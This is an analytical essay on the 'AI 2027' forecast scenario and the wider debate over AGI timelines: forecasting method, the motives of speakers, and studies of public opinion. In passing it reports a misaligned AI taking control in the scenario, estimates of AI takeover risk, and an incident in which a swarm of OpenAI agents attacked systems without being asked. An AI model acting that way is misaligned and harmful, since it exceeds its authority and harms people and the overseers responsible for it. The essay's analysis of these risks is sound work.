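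Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll reported that before the 1976 American presidential election he asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did, though neither had learned anything new about the election. He found a similar effect with a college football team's coming season. These were brief exercises about familiar events, so we can't infer from them how strongly a long story about superintelligence would affect anyone.

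### Ten likely steps

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35%. A reader who nods along at every step may finish the story feeling about 90% sure of it, although the story is more likely to be wrong than right.

Some steps in AI 2027 make later ones more likely, so their separate probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Lifland thinks that if AI takes over coding very soon, it will probably also move quickly from there to superintelligence, because both would mean that progress takes less computing power and research than people feared. Suppose each of these events has a 30% chance when considered alone. The chance of both would be 9% if they were independent, but 21% if the first raised the chance of the second to 70%.

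Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by multiplying the probabilities of the steps together and treating the result as the chance of a catastrophe, when it is only the chance of this particular route to one. China might never steal the model, for example, and OpenBrain might race against another American company instead. Lifland thought the biological weapon was one of many ways the story could end once everyone depended on misaligned AI. If such an AI took control, he put the chance that it would kill everybody, the event readers are most likely to remember, at less than 50%, though he recalled that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

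A realistic story has to include some unlikely events, even though any particular one will probably be wrong. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. Someone who picks the most likely outcome every month will write a story in which nothing extraordinary happens, but over five years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%.

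### Characters, numbers and a choice

An author who gives the actors names and motives has to ask what each would do. In the scenario, OpenBrain tells the government about its most powerful systems because it would be worse off if officials later caught it hiding them. This is a useful idea about how companies might behave, and readers can argue with it. But an understandable motive also makes an event feel explained, and readers can easily slip from "they would have a reason to do this" to "they will do this". Readers may also identify OpenBrain with a company they already distrust, even though AI 2027 uses a fictional company to avoid singling anyone out.

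A panel beside the text of AI 2027 shows forecasts that change as the reader scrolls, and separate supplements cover computing power, security, AI goals, timelines and the speed of takeoff. This detail lets specialists find errors that they couldn't find in a vague story. Critics did find problems in the timelines model, and Lifland accepted some of them. Other readers may infer from the supplements that the authors calculated the date and then wrote the story around it.

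The year in AI 2027 came from Kokotajlo's own estimate when the team began writing. Lifland explained that the estimates of computing power came early and went straight into the story, but the timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. Those forecasts had some influence on the spacing of milestones and otherwise served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

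The timelines model also depends heavily on judgement. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete by the time a person would need for them, and the model extends the trend in that length. Lifland gave a 45% weight to exponential growth, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. He suspected that growth would be faster than exponential, but he gave exponential and faster growth equal weight because he saw little evidence for his view and knew that others disagreed.

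A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the length takes six months to double, and each later doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time that the one before it took. All the doublings, however many there are, then fit into 6/(1 − r) months, after which AI can complete tasks of any length:

| Each doubling takes | Time until AI can complete tasks of any length |
|---|---|
| 80% as long as the last | 2.5 years |
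| 90% as long | 5 years |
| 95% as long | 10 years |

The second doubling takes 5.4 months if r is 90% and 5.7 months if it is 95%. This difference of about nine days would be very hard to detect in real data, yet it moves the final date by five years. The team's models are more elaborate and allow for changes in computing power, but Lifland considers the difficulty of choosing this curve one of the models' biggest limitations.

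The choice between two endings shows readers which decision the authors thought mattered. Lifland worried that a single ending would make the team look more confident than they were, and he thought two would appeal to more people. When writing the second ending, the team tried for a while to reach a good outcome that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but they couldn't make the politics believable.

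The fork comes late, however, and both endings share everything before it, including the theft, the automation of research and the arrival date. A reader choosing between racing and slowing down has already accepted, at least for the sake of the story, that superintelligence is about to arrive. Slowing down also looks like the wise vote, since nearly everyone dies otherwise. The foreword may be right that this isn't a recommendation, but many readers will take it as one.

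### The argument over the title

When the team began drafting in early 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median year for AGI. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028. Lifland's median was 2031. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because, as Alexander admitted, "it would be annoying to change". Alexander subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about a fifth of possible futures would move faster.

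As the example of the invented forecaster showed, the most likely year can come before the median. The title is therefore defensible but easy to misread. Lifland told AXRP that it led more people to focus on the timeline than he had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the team's median. He was still glad that many readers now believed AGI could come soon, because the team had been trying to convey that.

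A story written one likely event at a time can easily finish far too early, a related problem that would remain under any title. Imagine a project with five steps, each of which has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. If every step takes its most likely time, the project finishes in 15 months. But that happens only 8% of the time, and both the median and the single most likely total are 27 months. AI 2027 isn't quite this simple, because it checked the overall date against its own forecasts and didn't just add up the steps.

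In a note added to the foreword on 22 November 2025, the team explained that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Two months later they published a longer correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They objected to articles that presented 2027 as a confident prediction, and to others that compared their old mode with a new median, which made their views seem to have changed more than they had. One of these articles was a Guardian story that also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (2026). The journalists made mistakes, but the misunderstanding was predictable, because the team had put 2027 in the title and, as they conceded, hadn't displayed their old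 medians very prominently.

Some critics object to the whole exercise. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus again called AI 2027 "a work of fiction" and wished people would take it less seriously. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled.

AI 2027 argues in its foreword that concrete predictions, together with public disagreement, will let people see years later who was right. Lifland, a co-author, accepts that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but he thinks specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is unlikely. For example, the team had to choose a particular goal for the scenario's misaligned AI, and he recalls giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The team also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios,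 though Lifland was disappointed with the entries.

This is a good defence of the supplements and of the story's near-term predictions, because a forecast of a test score for August can be proved wrong, unlike a bare claim that AI will become "transformative". It is a weaker defence of the story as a whole. If the authors thought every detail unlikely, we learn very little when one fails. The absence of AGI at the end of 2027 also wouldn't refute a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance by then. We need many predictions to judge a forecaster's probabilities, and a reader who remembers only the year in the title has just one.

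### Who read it, and what it did to them

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said over a million people had read it. But visitors didn't necessarily read the scenario, which is long, and nobody knows how many finished it. Lifland put the response at about the 90th percentile of his expectations.

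One known reader of *AI 2027* is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who wrote a recommendation for the foreword, with the reminder that "nobody has a crystal ball". The most prominent known reader is JD Vance, the American vice-president. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast, and the newspaper headlined the published version "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Vance was Douthat's next guest. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), he told Douthat that he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on", though he hadn't listened to the episode.

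Vance didn't give the paper's title, but it was almost certainly AI 2027. Axios' *First look* (2026) states without qualification that he read it, and Marcus slightly overstates the case by writing that Vance mentioned it by name. Vance's other answers give little sign that it persuaded him. He expected AI to make workers more productive without replacing many of them, and he worried more about teenagers' relationships with chatbots. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause a dangerous AI, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. OpenBrain's committee faces the same dilemma, but the argument was common long before the scenario, so we can't tell whether he got it there.

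No published experiment appears to have measured how AI 2027 affects its readers. Researchers could give some people the scenario and others a plain list of the same forecasts, then compare their beliefs. They could also test versions of the story that differ only in the year.

The most closely related experiments are about other risks. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI system about how an event would affect their own lives. One experiment, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants wrote these personalised stories, some read a fixed scenario from a NATO workshop, and others used the AI system to write about something unrelated. The personalised stories made the risk feel closer by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the fixed scenario and by 0.90 compared with unrelated writing. (A standard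 deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) They also increased support for protecting satellites, by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the fixed scenario and 0.67 compared with unrelated writing.

The fixed scenario is the more useful comparison for AI 2027, because AI 2027 is also the same for every reader, apart from the choice of ending. Subtracting one result from the other suggests that the fixed scenario made the risk feel about half a standard deviation closer than unrelated writing did, but increased policy support by only about 0.13 standard deviations, which could be noise. In the other experiment, on cuts to science funding, even the personalised stories made the cuts feel much closer but barely changed attitudes. A scenario may therefore make a danger feel near without making people want to do much more about it.

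Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. The study had no comparison group, its audience had chosen to come, and Soares co-wrote the book, so it is weak evidence about the public. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that stories had more effect on people who knew less about the topic. If AI 2027 works the same way, it probably had its largest effect on newcomers, who were the least able to tell which of its details had evidence behind them.

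### A scenario that does recommend something

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. In this story the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. AI companies make their research public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The authors call it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They don't expect governments to adopt the plan, but they do predict what would happen if governments did.

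They wrote it as a scenario because they think most AI policy proposals stop looking workable when somebody tries to describe in detail a plausible world in which they succeed. This is a sensible test, and it resembles what happened when they couldn't write a safer ending for AI 2027. But Tversky and Kahneman's result applies to hopeful stories too. A detailed account of a treaty working can make the treaty seem more likely to work, even if every added detail could go wrong. Semafor's reviewer compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. When he suggested that an optimistic message might sell better, Kokotajlo replied that the goal had been careful analysis and that he hoped others would write something more inspiring.

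The defence that readers can check concrete claims is also less useful for AI 2040. Events will test AI 2027 whatever governments do, but they can test most of AI 2040's predictions only if governments first adopt something like its plan. The year in the title also has a different meaning. According to the AI Futures Project's launch post, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this story if the two governments hadn't acted. Anyone who takes the new title for a forecast, as many people did with the old one, will think the authors expect superintelligence ten years later than it would arrive in their story without the plan.

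## Who says AGI is near, and what they ask for

The AI 2027 team expects AGI soon and wants governments to delay it. Others expect it about as soon but want the United States to build it first, or want investors to fund it. Each of these demands needs a further premise besides "AGI is near". Speakers often leave that premise out, although it is usually what they disagree about.

### From a near date to a demand

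Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want AI companies to stop. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky's demand for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large new training runs. Yudkowsky thinks that if anyone builds superhuman AI under conditions like today's, everyone will most likely die. To justify a ban, he also has to assume that nobody will learn to build it safely in the time left, and that governments can enforce a ban everywhere. If they can't, the ban would leave AGI to whoever ignored it.

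Paul Christiano called for a much narrower pause in November 2026. He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%, and higher if companies race ahead without precautions. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms because "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to extract most of their algorithmic work. He thought improving security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board, and he admitted that few people share his view. His proposal assumes that the companies would use those months well and that pausing later would be harder. Someone could accept both assumptions and still think Yudkowsky is far too pessimistic.

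In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders also called for an immediate halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel replied "Pause to do what?" and argued that a halt could make a takeover more likely.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants AI companies to slow down now, but he thinks the pause that people called for in 2023 would have taught researchers little about the risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying the risks at that time to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal. On this view, a delay is more useful when AGI is near, because researchers then have models worth studying. Amodei was also responding to a recent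 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he instead proposes a law that would, among other things, make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would delay a superhuman AI researcher (the AI Futures Project's term for AI that matches the best people at AI research and can fully automate it) by about two months. He supports the rule but doesn't think it would slow progress nearly enough by itself. Amodei's case against a pause depends on the premise that the right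 choices can make the risk very small without one, and Lifland disputes that premise.

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and urged the United States to hurry to keep its lead over China. Lindsay quotes him predicting that the technology would provide "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage" and be able to overthrow the American government. The case for racing therefore depends on the United States being able to keep its lead and control a machine that could overthrow its government. Christiano also worries about China but concludes that companies should stop improving algorithms that China could easily steal.

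Investors can take a near date as a reason to invest now. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, who said at the White House launch of the Stargate data-centre project in January 2025 that "AGI is coming very, very soon", with superintelligence to follow. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was less precise in his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, where he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean six years or fourteen. Barkett quotes Altman's claim that the path there "is paved with compute, energy, and human will", the first two of which money can buy.

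A little arithmetic shows how much the date matters to an investor. Suppose AGI will eventually pay $100, and the investor discounts future money by 15% a year because the venture is risky. The payment is worth

100 / 1.15³ ≈ $66

today if it comes in three years, and

100 / 1.15²⁰ ≈ $6

if it comes in twenty. Moving the date makes the same machine worth about eleven times as much. But the investor also has to believe that the companies spending the money now will be the ones to collect, and that profits will still mean something once AGI exists.

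The heads of AI labs can make more than one of these demands at once. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Anthropic was preparing to go public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market.

Hardly any laboratory head openly asks the public to leave AGI to the companies building it. Amodei's account of why he helped to found Anthropic comes fairly close. He thought a careful company could succeed commercially and so pull its rivals towards better safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says this works best for the company in the lead, and concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. A near date helps this argument because laws take time, so a company may be the only body able to act soon enough. But the argument also depends on commercial pressure not corrupting the careful company first,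 which is harder to believe when that company is months away from an enormous prize. Amodei also asks for legislation, mandatory testing and outside evaluators, so he doesn't want companies to decide alone. Critics attribute to the industry the full argument that the public should leave AGI to its builders.

### What the critics say the date is for

The best-known critique concerns priorities and money. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other one. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate. He argued that the world should build more data centres because people are bad at coordinating to fix the climate and AGI has the best chance of doing it. AI Now observes that people who promised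 to solve social problems with technology used to at least have to explain how the technology would work, whereas believers in AGI can leave AGI to work that out.

AI Now also thinks the promise of AGI keeps investment coming. Companies have improved AI largely by adding data and computing power, which only a few of them can afford, and that promise justifies spending more on both. Warnings of extinction help the companies too, the institute argues, because they make flawed products sound all-powerful and make it seem vital to keep those products from China. The institute cites as a precedent the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, and it failed even by its own standards.

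This account is based on companies' public statements, press reports and an analysis of who benefits. These are reasonable evidence that AGI is a useful sales pitch, but they don't show how much of the money would have arrived anyway, from people who only wanted to profit from chatbots and coding tools. AI Now also exaggerates when it writes that companies constantly say AGI is "months or weeks away". One of its own notes cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said five to ten years. Later evidence counts against its view that AI can only remix what people have already made. By November 2026, Christiano could point to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. But companies could exaggerate the speed of progress even if progress were fast.

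Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain why the promise of AGI lasts so long. He uses "deep hype" to mean a promise to transform civilisation that reaches so far into a vague future that nobody can check it, so it can keep attracting money and attention. Ordinary hype rises quickly and often ends in disappointment. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype, including what AGI means, what it would be used for and when it might arrive. A vague promise also survives failure better than a narrow one because its promoters can rebrand it. Venture capital suits such promises because it funds companies that are not yet profitable. Investors can present an extreme gamble as a moral duty if the company claims to be protecting humanity's future.

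Belsunces Gonçalves describes his paper as theoretical. It combines earlier research on hype with statements by people in the AGI industry. The theory fits "AGI will transform everything eventually" better than it fits a short timeline, because a prediction of superintelligence by the end of 2027 is fairly easy to check. Someone who makes that prediction can still avoid being shown wrong by changing the definition, so it matters whether they fixed one when they gave the date. Hanna and Bender mention a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by whether it could generate $100 billion in profit. A company could meet that definition without building anything that most people would call AGI.

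Belsunces Gonçalves also says that those who championed AGI, including longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future), reject democratic regulation. This seems too sweeping for the wider AGI debate, since the worldwide moratorium Yudkowsky proposes would require far more government intervention than most critics of the industry want.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that the common forecast of AGI in five to twenty years serves a purpose. He says it is near enough to justify massive investment at once, yet far enough away to put off being held to account. But people who honestly don't know when something will happen might also say "a decade or two". His explanation also fits the newest forecasts poorly. Christiano gave superintelligence a 1 in 3 chance within a year, which is too soon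 to put off being held to account for long.

O'Sullivan relies mostly on history and funding. He traces the idea of superintelligence from the nuclear strategists of the 1950s to Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and then looks at who funded work on it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation. Its donors paid for research on AI risk, and it encouraged its members to take jobs in government and the large laboratories. This helps explain why the idea reached so many powerful people. It isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive, since people can also spend money spreading true ideas.

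He then turns to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman but had to take him back after the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity". The episode suggests that commercial interests won, but the board members who dismissed Altman acted against those interests, and most of them lost their seats, so at least some people must have taken the mission seriously.

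Barkett's evidence is the narrowest and the most specific, a close reading of two 2024 essays, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei begins by explaining that he had avoided writing about the benefits of AI because he didn't want to sound like a propagandist and disliked executives who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan and eliminate most cancers. Barkett calls this a "self-exemption move", because criticising prophets makes a writer seem reasonable enough to make prophecies of his own. Altman makes the same move more briefly, with a sentence or two about serious risks before he returns to the tremendous upside.

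Both men also make AGI seem inevitable. Altman presents it as the next stage after the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked", which leaves out everyone who decided to fund it. Neither essay mentions competitors or revenue, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice, but readers can easily conclude that companies like theirs are indispensable. Barkett agrees that executives write like this to keep investors happy, but finds that explanation incomplete. He thinks the essays also help create the role of trusted steward of humanity's future, which the writers then appear to fill.

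Two rivals with such different personalities wrote in the same way, so Barkett infers that their position as heads of AI companies explains at least part of the resemblance. He acknowledges that imitation or market pressure might explain some of it. One way to check would be to read hopeful essays about AI by people who don't run AI companies. If a university scientist used the same rhetorical techniques, they would seem to come from the genre rather than the job.

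Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, looks at who gains in national security. Scholars call exaggerating a threat to justify extraordinary measures "securitization". Lindsay thinks people did this with cyberwar, by talking about catastrophic attacks when the usual problem was espionage, and that they are now doing it with AGI. Defence contractors can sell more weapons if China might win a race to superintelligence. AI companies can sell products by promising paradise or warning of apocalypse, and can ask for safety rules that would burden smaller competitors.

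Lindsay also argues that the last book Henry Kissinger co-wrote contradicts itself. He says it predicts that AI will bring both order and chaos, and that AI will make intelligence untrustworthy while letting machines kill with great precision. He invokes the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. But these predictions don't strictly contradict each other, because an army could have precise weapons and unreliable intelligence, and a technology could unsettle the world before bringing a new order to it. The book may still be too vague to guide military commanders.

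Lindsay puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. His analysis of incentives can't support that estimate, but he also argues that computers lack the commitments and judgement that come from living in a social world. A reader who doubts this philosophical claim has little reason to accept the estimate, even if Lindsay is right about the contractors.

Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, is more worried about politicians who set goals in terms of AGI without knowing what it is. He examines the journalist Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. During the interview, the definition of AGI moved from doing "basically anything" a person could do at a computer, only better, to replacing people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that a calculator might satisfy the second definition.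 He also warns of "generality debt", which builds up when people put off hard decisions because a future AGI is supposed to make them. One example, from AI Now, is burning more energy now in the hope that AGI will fix the climate.

Salvaggio relies on his reading of such statements, an argument about which research gets funded, and a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey doesn't quite support his title, because a researcher could expect current methods to fail and still think that somebody will soon find a better one. His most useful observation may be that students rarely train for careers they think impossible, so people who doubt AGI seldom end up building it. A laboratory could therefore be full of sincere people who expect AGI much sooner than equally good researchers elsewhere do.

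### Replies to the argument from interest

Some people held these forecasts before there was much money in them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that human-level machine intelligence was as likely as not to arrive by 2028. DeepMind already had investors, so he had some financial interest, but Google hadn't bought it yet and the present boom was years away. Good and Vinge had given dates decades earlier, without a company to promote. Amodei says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he helped to found Anthropic, but that doesn't show he expected AGI soon.

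This is good evidence that today's money didn't create the belief, but money can still determine which believers the public hears from. If a hundred researchers had made honest guesses in 2011 about when AGI would arrive, those who said "soon" would have been more likely to start companies and find investors. Their guesses would dominate the news by 2026 even if nobody had changed their mind or lied.

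Other people who warn about AGI have no stake in a laboratory, or gave one up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him his shares. Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down the work that makes the companies valuable. They have incentives too, since they sell books and depend on donors, but a motive to sell books doesn't explain well why a laboratory gains from the warning. AI Now's answer is that such people speed up the industry whatever they intend. Their sincerity and finances can't settle that claim, because it is about the effects of their warnings.

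Another reply is that a company interested only in money wouldn't tell the public that its product might kill everyone, since this invites regulation. Lindsay and Karpf both answer that regulation can help large companies. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his September proposals "all benefit Anthropic", because they would make competitors adopt practices Anthropic already has. He also expects the proposed outside evaluators to fail, because they would work beside Anthropic's engineers for perhaps a fifth of the pay and would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

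This is a serious objection to the evaluators, but as a theory of motive it risks being impossible to disprove, because a company can be said to be protecting its profits whether it opposes regulation or supports it. Karpf avoids this problem by predicting that Amodei will revise his proposals whenever they get in Anthropic's way. Two months later, Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's releases and even its internal training. This is only weak evidence against Karpf, because it is easy to propose a law that may never pass, and a limit on every company's speed could suit the one in the lead.

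A company's voluntary actions are better evidence. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using new models to improve their successors. Lifland thinks that keeping this up during very rapid progress would delay the development of a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks. That is a real but small sacrifice for a company in a race. Karpf draws his comparison with a much larger sacrifice, and he remarks that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

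### How much to discount an interested speaker

Suppose, then, that the critics are right about the motive. A listener starts by giving AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and then hears two experts say that it will. These numbers are invented:

| Speaker | Chance of saying "soon" if AGI is near | Chance of saying "soon" if it isn't | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
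| An expert with nothing to gain | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| A company head who is raising money | 95% | 90% | 21% |

Each estimate supposes that the listener hears only that speaker. For the company head, the calculation is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

The company head's statement is nearly worthless as evidence because they would probably have said the same thing anyway, so it should leave the listener's estimate roughly where it started. Somebody's interest in saying "soon" is not a reason to think AGI is far away, and the listener would need such a reason to go from 20% to something like Lindsay's zero.

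*AGI Hype*, an online forum post, argues for suspicion of AI companies because they should prefer policies aimed at AGI to policies aimed at ordinary AI products. If AGI arrives, nobody can tell which kind would suit the industry better. If it doesn't, policies aimed at AGI leave the companies free to sell ordinary AI under loose rules. A commenter replied that they would still believe AGI was imminent even if predictions of it served mainly as hype. The poster agreed that the risk deserved attention and objected only to taking the industry's word for it.

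The comparison is incomplete because it treats every policy aimed at AGI as harmless to the industry if AGI doesn't arrive. That may be true of a committee that studies distant risks, but a ban on large training runs would ruin companies even if AGI were impossible. So predictions that AGI is near can help the industry when people use them to call for investment, but hurt it when people use them to call for a halt.

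Listeners can also wait for somebody else to check the companies' claims. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, was irritated when many people shortened their timelines in November 2026 after a report by METR, which tests AI systems. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks whether they really needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. Anyone who discounted the companies' word as heavily as in the table probably did need it. But the value of the check depends on METR's independence, and Karpf cites another critic who considers METR far too dependent on Anthropic's goodwill.

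### When a laboratory says progress isn't speeding up

Laboratories don't always say AGI is near when they have the chance, which suggests they don't always gain from saying it. Google DeepMind had a good opportunity in October 2026, when its AI systems were writing most of its production code and rivals were describing how AI had begun to speed up its own development. Yet its safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant speed-up in the company's progress. According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The model had scored above the company's usual trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

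This counts against the simplest version of the argument from interest, but reporting no speed-up may still have served the company's interests because it is reassuring. Developers use safety reports to persuade regulators and the public that their models are safe to release, and a laboratory that reported runaway progress there would invite people to stop it.

In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave the *Financial Times* a different account. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a significant factor in the company's stronger competitive position and faster releases. Readers of a financial newspaper might well find this explanation more attractive than steady progress and a bigger computing budget.

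Both accounts may be accurate. If research keeps getting harder, a company could need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace, and AI would then be a major factor in progress that wasn't accelerating. The company may also have learned something in the weeks between the two statements. But their emphasis differs as a more careful theory of interest would predict, with caution for people who might restrict the company and excitement for people who might invest in it. Two statements are too few to establish a pattern. Someone could test the theory properly by collecting what each laboratory told investors, regulators and the press in the same month, and checking whether investors consistently heard shorter AGI timelines than the others did.

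## Whether a nearer date changes public opinion

Campaigners who want a halt and executives who want investment both act as if people respond more strongly to something about to happen. This would make practical sense, since someone who thinks a machine will take their job in two years has more reason to ask for help than someone who thinks it will happen after they retire. Some psychologists also argue that distance in time changes how people think about an event, even when the timing makes no practical difference to them.

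According to construal level theory, people think abstractly about distant things and concretely about near ones. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, illustrate this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about well-dressed people and the value of celebrating the couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. If people think about AI this way, they would find it easier to picture a catastrophe in their own lives if it were predicted for 2028 rather than 2060. They might then worry about it more and support policies to prevent it.

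That last step could fail even if the theory is right, because the theory also predicts that people judge distant plans mainly by how desirable they are and near ones by how feasible they are. An imminent danger might therefore make voters think harder about what a policy would cost and whether it would work.

There is also little evidence for the first step. Calderon and colleagues tested the theory in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants, of whom 2,941 took part in a repeat of an influential 1998 experiment on distance in time. Participants chose between two descriptions of everyday actions, one about the steps involved and a more abstract one about the purpose, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door. Thinking about the distant future made people's answers more abstract by 0.92 standard deviations in the original experiment, a very large effect,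 but the difference was 0.08 in the repeat.

The new effect is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a person thinking about the distant future would give more abstract answers than a person thinking about the near future 74% of the time according to the original result, but only 52% of the time according to the new one, where chance alone would give 50%. Most participants were students' age, and the experiment measured abstract thinking, not worry or support for policies. A near date could still affect those in some other way, but the theory is no longer a strong reason to expect that it will.

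### 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of the date itself in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), published in *The Journal of Politics*. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", meaning AI that could replace workers in a wide range of professions, including teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group read no forecast.

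Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for job retraining.

Generally, the nearer dates increased neither worry about technological unemployment nor support for these policies. Menon and Zhang did find that the three groups that had read a forecast, taken together, were more worried than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

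Menon's university, UC Merced, reported in a press article, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), that shorter timelines made respondents "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs. That doesn't match the paper's abstract, and it is hard to reconcile with the article's later statement that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss.

That detail is odd, because someone who was 40 at the time of the survey will be 76 in 2060 and probably retired, but it doesn't show that a distant date worries people more than a near one. If the groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a difference between two groups had to reach about 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If, for example, the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 text by 0.08 (invented figures), only the first effect would be significant,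 yet the gap of 0.05 between them could easily be chance. Pooling the groups makes smaller effects detectable, which may be why the pooled increase in worry was clearer than the effects of the separate texts.

### Disbelief or settled views

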